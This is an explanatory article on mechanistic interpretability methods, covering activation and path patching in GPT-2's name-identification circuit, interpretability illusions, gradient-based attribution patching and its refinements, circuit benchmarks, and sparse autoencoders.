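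Some differences between the prompts' activations can't affect the output. Each MLP in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 neuron activations into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations have no influence on what the layer writes, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Two prompts could differ greatly along those dimensions and still produce the same MLP output. But a small difference can matter a great deal if later components are sensitive to it. Listing the differences therefore helps to pick candidates, but only a swap can test them.

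### Restoring the behaviour or breaking it

The procedure above is called denoising, because it puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. Noising instead puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. The two tests can give different results.

Suppose heads A and B both detect that "John" is repeated, and a later head needs the signal from either one. Restoring either head in the corrupted run brings back the behaviour, but corrupting A alone in the clean run does nothing, because B still supplies the signal. If the later head instead needs both signals, restoring A alone does nothing, because B's signal is still missing, but corrupting either head in the clean run breaks the behaviour.

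| Swap | Either head is enough | Both heads are required |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A alone | Restores the behaviour | No effect |
| Noise A alone | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a successful denoising swap as evidence that an activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a successful noising swap as evidence that it was necessary to maintain it. Each claim depends on the state of the rest of the model, which is corrupted in the denoising test and clean in the noising test. A swap that has no effect doesn't show that the component is irrelevant, because each test can miss a component that the other would detect.

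*reward-lens* (2026) is a library for studying models that score text by how much people would prefer it. It labels its noising mode "necessity" and its denoising mode "sufficiency". These labels are convenient but too strong without qualification.

An activation may be only a small part of the mechanism even when restoring it fully recovers the model's clean behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects both words and the head's output. Restoring this cross-section of the circuit is enough to recover the answer. Noising finds the neuron, the head and both word embeddings, because corrupting any required component breaks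 the circuit.

Datasets often include every pair in both orders, as in the TransformerLens tutorial. Denoising one pair is then the same run as noising the reversed pair, so the two averages are identical. Denoising and noising are separate tests only if the corrupted prompt does not elicit the behaviour at all, for example because it uses three unrelated names.

### Searching from coarse to fine

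Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces of the model. The residual stream at one layer and position contains everything the model has computed there so far, so swapping it is least likely to miss something.

The tutorial's prompts have 15 tokens, including the start marker, so swapping each token's activation at each of the 12 layers takes 180 swaps. Nearly all of the effect was at the second name in the early layers, then moved to the final "to" in layers 7 and 8. Swapping the residual stream at the right position recovered almost the whole logit difference, which averaged 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones.

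The tutorial next swapped the output of each attention layer and each MLP. Attention mattered at the second name in early layers and at the final position in later ones. Only the first MLP mattered much. The tutorial's author suspects that this MLP acts as an extension of the embedding, in which case swapping its output at the second name is much like swapping the name itself. Zhang and Nanda note that it has a large influence on GPT-2's output regardless of the task, so a high score there is weak evidence of how the model chooses a name.

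Testing the heads one by one took another 144 swaps. This revealed the six heads in the early and middle layers that attribution had missed, as well as some of the late heads.

Two parts of a head's computation can be swapped separately: its attention weights and its values. The head forms a query at the position where it writes and compares it with a key from each position it can attend to. These comparisons determine the attention weights. The head also computes a value at each position, and the weights determine how much of each value it copies. Swapping only the values tests what the head copies, while swapping only the weights tests which positions it copies from.

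The values mattered for the middle heads, which attend to the second name in both prompts but read different information there. For the early and late heads, the attention weights mattered. The late heads have the same two names available in both prompts but attend to a different one in each. The effects of the two partial swaps added up to roughly the effect of swapping the head's whole output.

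Swapping one small component at a time can also miss effects. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together gave more pronounced peaks than restoring each layer alone and summing the effects. Their single-head swaps missed some of the main copying heads, and they concluded that finding the full circuit had required both manual inspection and path patching.

### Path patching

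Swapping single components shows which ones matter but not how they connect. Component A might affect the model's output only through component B, or A might affect it directly while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or cancels it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't distinguish these arrangements but path patching can, because it limits the swap to the route between one sender and one receiver.

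Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to trace the name circuit. Suppose the sender is L8H6 and the receiver is the query of L9H9. The steps are:

1. Run the original sentence and a version with three unrelated names, storing the activations from both.
2. Rerun the original with L8H6's output taken from the other sentence. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLPs and normalization recompute.
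3. Record the query that L9H9 would form from this altered stream.
4. Rerun the original with only that query changed, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks every route from L8H6 to L9H9 that passes through a third head, but leaves routes through MLPs open. This is a noising test, so a large drop in the logit difference means the model was using the connection.

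The receiver can also be the final vector, in which case the method measures a sender's direct effect on the logits. According to *APP* (2025), path patching is one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, but circuit discovery still takes a lot of computation. Each receiver needs a new round of tests over all possible senders.

### The circuit for the name task

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. At each stage they also examined attention patterns to work out what the new heads were doing.

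Patching direct paths to the logits revealed the three copying heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, and the two heads that lower the right name's logit. The name movers seemed to copy whatever they attended to, so the researchers next looked for what controlled their attention. Patching paths into the name movers' queries revealed the four steering heads.

Patching paths into the steering heads' values at the second "John" revealed two pairs of heads. One pair attends from the second "John" to the first, and the other attends to the word after the first, here "went", as induction heads typically do. Such heads normally help to continue a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A occurs again, they raise the score of B. They rely on earlier heads that record at each position which token came before it. Patching paths into the induction heads' keys identified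 two of these earlier heads.

Further tests added a few weaker heads, bringing the circuit to 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Record at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and signal the repeat |
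| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry the signal to the final "to" and steer attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are disabled |

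Wang and colleagues found the backup group only after they disabled all three name movers and repeated the path patching. The group's boundary is partly arbitrary, since they kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another group. These heads don't all behave alike. L11H2, for example, attends more to the first "John" than to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) could be telling the name movers to avoid the *name* "John" or to avoid the *position* where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping in these heads' outputs from altered sentences:

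- Random new names in the same positions reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45.
- Exchanging the first two names, so that John came first but was still the giver, reduced it to −0.99.
- Making Mary the giver, which inverts both kinds of information, reduced it to −3.16.

Position therefore matters more than the name. In a simple additive fit to all the combinations tested, position had a weight of 2.31 and the name had a weight of 0.99. The position signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing only the position information in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name information caused less than 8%.

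The circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference when the other heads were ablated, but it includes only attention heads. Disabling any one MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together reversed the model's preference, with a logit difference of −1.1. The 26 heads evidently depend on MLP computations that the circuit doesn't describe.

### Testing a set of paths

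Path patching can also test a complete hypothesis about which routes matter. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths by writing out the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds to the stream, this gives:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

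In a normal run, all four copies are the same. To test the claim that $f_1$ doesn't use $f_0$'s output, one replaces only $x_3$ with a different input. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same.

They applied this to the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. On a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as treating the induction heads as irrelevant and 100% is a perfect match to the model's loss on every token, the standard account scored 28.2%. Including more routes through the first layer's heads raised the score to 48.6%. The attention patterns looked much as the account predicts, so relying on them alone would have made the account seem more accurate than it was.

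### What the chosen contrast leaves out

Patching can find only the mechanisms that the two prompts use differently. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts can find the components that distinguish the two people. A component that recognizes political leaders, or one that establishes that the answer should be a country, does the same thing on both prompts, so swapping its output has no effect even if the component is essential.

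Results can also change from one kind of prompt to another within what looks like a single task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun used noising to score the model's more than 79,000 connections, then compared the rankings.

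With a similarity cutoff of 0.6 rank correlation, the 64 combinations formed about five families. Additions with the longer number first fell into a different family from those with it second. The model's accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points between some additions and their reversed versions, so the division may reflect a real difference in how the model handles them. With a cutoff of 0.4, all the combinations formed one family, which suggests that they share some important components. An "addition circuit" found using one combination of lengths would probably include these shared components but could miss others.

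Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow contrasts for exploring what a component tracks, and a much wider range of prompts for confirming a circuit.

### States that no prompt would produce

A patched run combines activations from two different sentences, which may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. For example, Wang and colleagues swapped activations between "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the version that begins "When John and Mary". The correct next word in both is "Mary". Yet when the S-inhibition heads' outputs came from the other word order, the model on average preferred "John". The heads were steering attention away from John's position in the other sentence, which was Mary's position in this one.

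The conflict is informative here because the experimenters created it on purpose, but in a routine sweep it can inflate a score. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched two word positions in film reviews given to Pythia-410m and restored 120.3% of the clean effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Patching those two positions changed the output more than replacing the entire review did. This happened in only one of the seven models in that experiment, but it is a reason not to read the normalized score as a share of a fixed total.

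*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes the model too far from activations it could really have. An activation from another real sentence is at least a natural value for that component, even if its combination with the model's other activations is unnatural.

### Swapping only part of a vector

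Researchers often want to know which direction within an activation carries a piece of information, so they swap only the part along that direction. With $v$ as a direction of length one, and $p$ as an activation's projection on it, the patched activation is:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{original}})\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a popular way to find the direction, trains $v$ so that the swap changes the model's output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a swap can succeed along a direction the model was not using.

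Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as twice the second value plus the third. The output therefore always equals $x$, which reaches it through the third value. The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we now run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2 + 1 = 5$. The swap appears to locate where the network stores its input, although it leaves the third value unchanged. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second value.

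Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They looked for the position signal in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but plays a negligible part in the known circuit. They swapped activations between sentences that introduced the two names in opposite orders, and measured how much this reduced the correct name's lead over the other. Swapping the MLP's full activation increased the lead by about 8%, while swapping along a single direction found by DAS reduced it by 46.7%.

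They then removed the part of that direction that has no influence on the MLP's output. This should have made little difference if the MLP had been carrying the signal along this direction, but the effect fell to 13.5%. In the corresponding test of a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues consider this second direction faithful to the model's computation, and regard swaps in the residual stream as less prone to the illusion.

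In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network lends the objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden values would make the "illusory" direction the faithful one, but they answer that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

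Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to examine these cases without first deciding what counts as an illusion. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

DAS tends to find such parts when its training rewards ever larger effects. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one learned direction in the final vector moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire vector. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of the full swap, rather than to maximize the probability of the desired answer, removed most of the excess.

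The full swap is a useful check on any learned direction and takes only one more run per pair of prompts. In the layer 8 MLP, the learned direction accounts for 46.7% and the full swap for −8%, so by subtraction the rest of the activation contributes roughly −55%.

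## Estimating many swaps at once with gradients

Exact activation patching takes one run of the model per activation. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the model also has 36,864 MLP neurons. Swapping each neuron at each of the fourteen tokens in the sentence about Mary and John would take 516,096 runs for one pair of prompts. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

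Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one backward pass. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* as a linear approximation to activation patching.

### From a swap to a gradient

Let $m$ be the metric, here Mary's logit minus John's. A component has the activation $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one. Putting $a'$ into the clean run changes the metric by $m(a') - m(a)$. If the metric responds to the activation in roughly a straight line, its slope at $a$ is enough to predict the change:

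$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a m$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ gives the rate at which the metric changes with each coordinate of the activation. Suppose a head's output is $(2, 1)$ on the clean prompt and $(0.5, 3)$ on the corrupted one, and the gradient is $(0.4, -0.1)$. The difference is $(-1.5, 2)$, and its dot product with the gradient is $-0.6 - 0.2 = -0.8$, so the swap should lower Mary's lead by about 0.8 logits.

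One forward pass on each prompt gives every $a$ and $a'$. A backward pass through the clean run then computes the gradient at every layer and position as it moves from the output back to the embeddings. After that, estimating the effect of swapping a component takes only a subtraction and a dot product.

This estimates the effect of a noising swap. For denoising, the analyst takes the gradient on the corrupted run instead, and the result can differ because the gradient may differ between the two runs.

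### Activation times gradient

Setting $a'$ to zero gives an estimate of the effect of removing the component's output. Reversing the sign, so that helpful components score above zero, gives $a\cdot\nabla_a m$, or activation times gradient. This needs only one prompt, but it also gives nonzero scores to components whose output is the same on both prompts, which attribution patching scores at zero.

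Activation times gradient looks much like direct logit attribution, since both multiply a component's output by a direction. The difference is in what the direction includes. For a component with output $c$ at the last position, the chain rule gives:

$$\nabla_c m = \nabla_{x_{\text{final}}} m + \sum_{k\ \text{later}} \Big(\frac{\partial c_k}{\partial c}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_{x_{\text{final}}} m$$

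where $c_k$ is the output of a later component. With the normalization scale $\sigma$ held fixed, the first term is $d/\sigma$, so multiplying it by $c$ gives exactly the direct logit attribution. The sum adds the effects that pass through later components, which makes the whole expression an estimate of the total effect.

The heads that detect the repeated "John" write at an earlier position, so only the sum is available for them. It can still attribute an effect to them, because the backward pass runs through the heads that carry their signal to the final "to". But the estimate is accurate only to the extent that everything downstream responds linearly.

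### When the slope misleads

Suppose a component acts on the output through a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and a swap moves $x$ from 4 to −4. The output falls from 0.982 to 0.018, a change of −0.96. But the curve is nearly flat at 4, with a slope of about 0.0177, so the gradient predicts a change of only $-8 \times 0.0177 \approx -0.14$, which makes the component look far less important than it is.

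The same curve appears in attention. Kramár and colleagues point out that when a single key changes, the attention weight on its position is a sigmoid of the key's dot product with the query. If a swap cut a head's attention to "Mary" from 98% to 2%, the gradient would predict a drop of only 14 percentage points.

The gradient can also overestimate a change. Moving $x$ from 0 to 8 raises the sigmoid by 0.50, but the slope at 0 is 0.25, so the gradient predicts a rise of 2.0.

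Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at the start with an average of slopes along the way. The change in a function is exactly its average slope times the distance travelled, so a few well-spaced points can come close. For the move from 4 to −4, the slopes at 3, 1, −1 and −3 average 0.121, which gives $-8 \times 0.121 = -0.97$. With $Z$ points, the general formula is:

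$$(a'-a)\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\nabla_a m\Big|_{\,a + \frac{z-0.5}{Z}(a'-a)}$$

These points are the midpoints of equal steps. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints for patching because the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, whereas with endpoints it shrinks only in proportion to the number of steps.

If every component follows its own path from $a$ to $a'$, however, the method loses its advantage, because four backward passes for one head take more compute than making the swap.

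### Integrated gradients for connections

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids that computation by sharing one integration path across all connections between components. It builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores each connection. For a sender $u$ and a receiver $v$, the EAP score is the change in $u$'s output times the gradient at $v$'s input. EAP can score every pair with one set of gradients, whereas path patching needs new runs for each.

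EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients from these runs. All connections share the same runs, so with five blends EAP-IG takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP, however many connections the model has.

But the theory behind integrated gradients applies exactly only to the embeddings. For a head in layer 9, the averaged slope is a heuristic, because a blended run changes every component at once, while an exact swap directly changes only one. A variant blends the activations themselves, one layer at a time. This is closer to an exact swap, but the compute it needs grows with the number of layers as well as the number of steps.

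### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for important components that attribution patching ranks too low. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and treated each attention head's query, key, value and output as separate units. Their improved method, AtP*, fixes two kinds of failure in attribution patching.

One problem is the saturated attention described above. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the swapped query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the sigmoid example, it would start from the true change of −0.96. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

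The other failure occurs when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, the true total is 0.2. But if the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, making it −1.0, the component scores zero.

AtP* reduces such cancellations by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting scores. If the indirect effect in the example ran through a single layer of a twelve-layer model, blocking that layer would leave the direct effect of +1.0. After the method's rescaling, the component would score about 0.09, which is still too low but no longer zero.

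To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues ran the actual patches in order of each method's estimated effects and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat all the gradient-free alternatives they tried, such as swapping components in blocks or random subsets, and AtP* found some components that attribution patching had missed. On a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, the attention repair accounted for most of AtP*'s improvement on attention components in the 12-billion-parameter model.

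The evidence for cancellation is weaker. Of the three neurons that the second repair helped most, two had direct effects more than five times their total effects, as expected. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have caused its problem, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled.

Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt, so the second repair is less useful when averaging over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues suggest AtP* for a single pair of prompts and, for larger sets, plain attribution patching for neurons, with the attention repair added for attention components. They tested only the ranking, so their results don't show how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones.

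### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the two forward passes and one backward pass but changes the rules of the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique for explaining classifiers divides an output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the output.

Normalization is one reason that contributions estimated with ordinary gradients may not sum to Mary's lead. Doubling the final vector also doubles $\sigma$, so the normalized result stays the same and the gradient along the vector is zero. If an analyst lets $\sigma$ vary, the direct contributions, computed as activation times gradient, therefore sum to zero however large Mary's lead is. RelP treats $\sigma$ as a constant, as direct logit attribution does. It also holds the attention weights constant and treats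 a neuron's curved activation function as multiplication by a fixed number.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of name-task sentences in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also improved the estimates greatly for the residual stream, but less for attention outputs.

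A few layers may account for much of the increase in Pearson correlation from 0.006 to 0.956, because extreme values dominate this measure. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching was notably unreliable at the first MLP, which also has an unusually large effect.

Holding the attention weights constant also prevents the backward pass from capturing how the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. This may be one reason for the smaller gains on attention, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest choosing the rules more carefully.

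RelP and EAP-IG can also score the same components very differently. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied both to attention heads and MLPs in five models on six tasks. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The comparison doesn't show which method was closer to exact patching.

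### A second-order correction

A straight-line estimate ignores curvature, so another option is to measure the curvature and add it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, published in June, do this with the next term of the Taylor series. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ as the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, the estimate becomes:

$$\nabla_a m\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

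Differentiating the number $\nabla_a m\cdot\delta$ once more gives $H\delta$ directly. This takes a second backward pass but avoids building $H$, which would be enormous.

For the sigmoid's move from 4 to −4, the correction improves the estimate from −0.14 to −0.69. It can also make an estimate worse. For a move from 2 to −6, the true change is −0.88 and the gradient alone happens to give −0.84, but the corrected estimate is −3.40. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a version that splits the move into several smaller steps and corrects each one.

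They tested 14 combinations of model and task. Their error measure takes the five heads or other components with the largest true effects, averages the errors in their estimates, and divides by the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
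| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

The correction worked well on names in most models, but the single step more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M. None of the methods did well on facts, where the corrupted prompt had a random token in one position. Both multi-step methods should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller, so it is odd that both level off near 41% for Gemma-2-2B. Either the metric changes very abruptly along the path, or more steps won't fix part of the error.

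According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the swap, rather than from the component's own curvature. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates for neurons using only the neurons' own curvature produced errors above 750%.

In GPT-2, for example, attribution patching ranked L4H11 27th among the heads, though its true effect ranked seventh. A top-20 cutoff would have excluded it, but the one-step correction moved it up to 12th. L4H11 is one of the previous-token heads in the name circuit (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head).

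Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

It is less clear when the correction is worth the extra computation. Each component needs its own second-order calculation, which takes one forward and two backward passes, while an exact swap takes one forward pass. The warning score uses the same calculation, so it doesn't save compute. Zhang and Wang present the method as the only feasible second-order correction for models above 8 billion parameters, but they had to run exact patching on those models to measure the errors.

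### Which estimates find better circuits

Accurate estimates for individual components don't guarantee a good circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests the circuits themselves. For each method, it keeps the connections the method scores highest, gives everything else its activations from the corrupted prompt, and measures how much of the logit difference remains. It repeats this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and plots the results as a curve.

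The table gives the area between that curve and the full model's level, so lower scores are better and zero is perfect. The last column is for a set of difficult school science questions.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Gemma-2-2B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
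| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended embeddings does best on average. In these results, its clearest advantage over EAP is on Qwen, while EAP was slightly better on the science questions. The scores for neurons are poor partly because the benchmark counts all of a neuron's outgoing connections toward the circuit's size.

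The benchmark's other main score, where higher is better, is higher for circuits that raise the correct answer's lead, and the methods differ more on it. On the name task with Qwen, EAP-IG scored 1.63 and EAP scored 0.26, just below the 0.28 for random circuits.

On Qwen, exact patching of connections did far worse than either version of EAP-IG, even though EAP-IG is meant to approximate it. Exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it. They also point out that measuring each connection separately may not predict what happens when many are removed together, a problem that EAP and EAP-IG share.

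*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which connections to prune. On GPT-2 small's name task, this raised the second score to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended embeddings and 2.30 for exact patching. The team had results for only the two smallest models.

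Another team noticed that a connection's EAP-IG score could be positive on some examples and negative on others. It repeatedly resampled the examples and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. With other changes to how it chose connections, it matched or slightly improved on the best distance scores in several settings. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B, it did worse than EAP, with a distance of 0.45 against 0.09.

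### Ranking, confirming and sampling

Gradient estimates work best for deciding what to patch. For a model's layers, or the heads of a small model on short prompts, exact patching is fast enough that no estimate is needed. Kramár and colleagues also expect gradients to be less reliable for whole layers, because larger changes are less likely to have linear effects. The estimates are most useful for neurons and connections, which are numerous and usually have small effects.

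After ranking the components, the analyst patches the top candidates to measure their effects exactly. This removes the false positives and requires one run per candidate and pair of prompts. When averaging over prompts, it helps to rank components by the average absolute value of their estimates, as Kramár and colleagues do. Otherwise, a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the rest could be missed because its effects cancel out.

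Checking only the top-ranked components won't find important ones that were ranked too low, so some of the remaining runs should go to low-ranked components. If 300 of these, chosen at random, all have negligible effects, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the other low-ranked components have larger effects. But 1% of the half-million neuron activations in the example is still about 5,000. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the missed components were queries and keys whose swaps changed the attention weights a lot, so those deserve extra checks.

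They also describe a test that covers more components per run. Each run swaps a random subset of the components outside the top candidates. For each component, the analyst takes the average effect of the runs that swapped it and subtracts the average effect of the runs that didn't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect, and a statistical test then gives an upper limit on any effect the ranking could have missed.

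A random sample can also improve the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (October 2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that on a single prompt, the estimates for many neurons err in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, makes 256 exact measurements per layer, some on the top candidates and the rest on neurons drawn evenly from all parts of the ranking. It then uses the median error in the evenly drawn sample to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron.

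On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on top candidates. The reduction was 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where the 256 measurements covered 1% of a layer's neurons.

The sample used to calculate the correction has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the top candidates instead, the error on Gemma's name task nearly doubled. Corrections learned on earlier prompts are also risky. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B.

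The correction adds little for finding only the most important neurons. Guided-AP and simply checking the top candidates both found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

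## Attribution to learned features

Even an exact ranking of a model's neurons can be hard to interpret. When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a high score doesn't show which of them mattered on this prompt. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Attention heads and whole MLP layers are even coarser units, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) points out that they play many unrelated roles across different texts.

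Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer finer units by rewriting an activation $a$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$a = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each direction $d_i$ belongs to one latent, and $f_i$ is how active that latent is. Training reduces the error $\varepsilon$ while keeping nearly all the $f_i$ at zero. A dictionary can have millions of latents, of which perhaps a hundred are active on a given token. Many latents correspond to recognizable concepts.

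The earlier scores also apply here because this is again a sum. If $d$ is the Mary-minus-John direction, a latent in the final vector has a direct logit attribution of $f_i\,(d_i\cdot d)/\sigma$. For latents in earlier layers, the gradient estimates the effect of a swap, as it does for neurons.

Measuring how one latent affects another is harder. If latent A is active before an MLP and latent B after it, A's influence passes through thousands of neurons with nonlinear activation functions, so it depends on everything else in the MLP's input. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as decomposing the model's computations, whereas an SAE decomposes its representations. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one direction, applies a threshold and writes along another direction. If A and B are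 both transcoder features, A's direct contribution to B's input (leaving aside attention and normalization) is A's activation times the dot product of A's write direction and B's read direction, which is the same on every prompt.

### What reconstruction error does to the account

Neither kind of network reproduces the model's activations perfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. A circuit of latents requires SAEs at several layers, which could reduce performance further. Nanda agreed in a reply, but cautioned that the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find.

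According to Bushnaq, people overlook this because papers report the loss on a linear scale. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most compute. An SAE could miss half of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

An analyst can preserve the model's behaviour by adding the error $\varepsilon$ back as a separate term. The contributions then sum correctly, but part of the total comes from a vector with no description. In an invented example, if the latents contribute 2.0 to Mary's lead and the error contributes 1.0, a third of the lead is unexplained, and the most important feature may be one that the SAE never learned.

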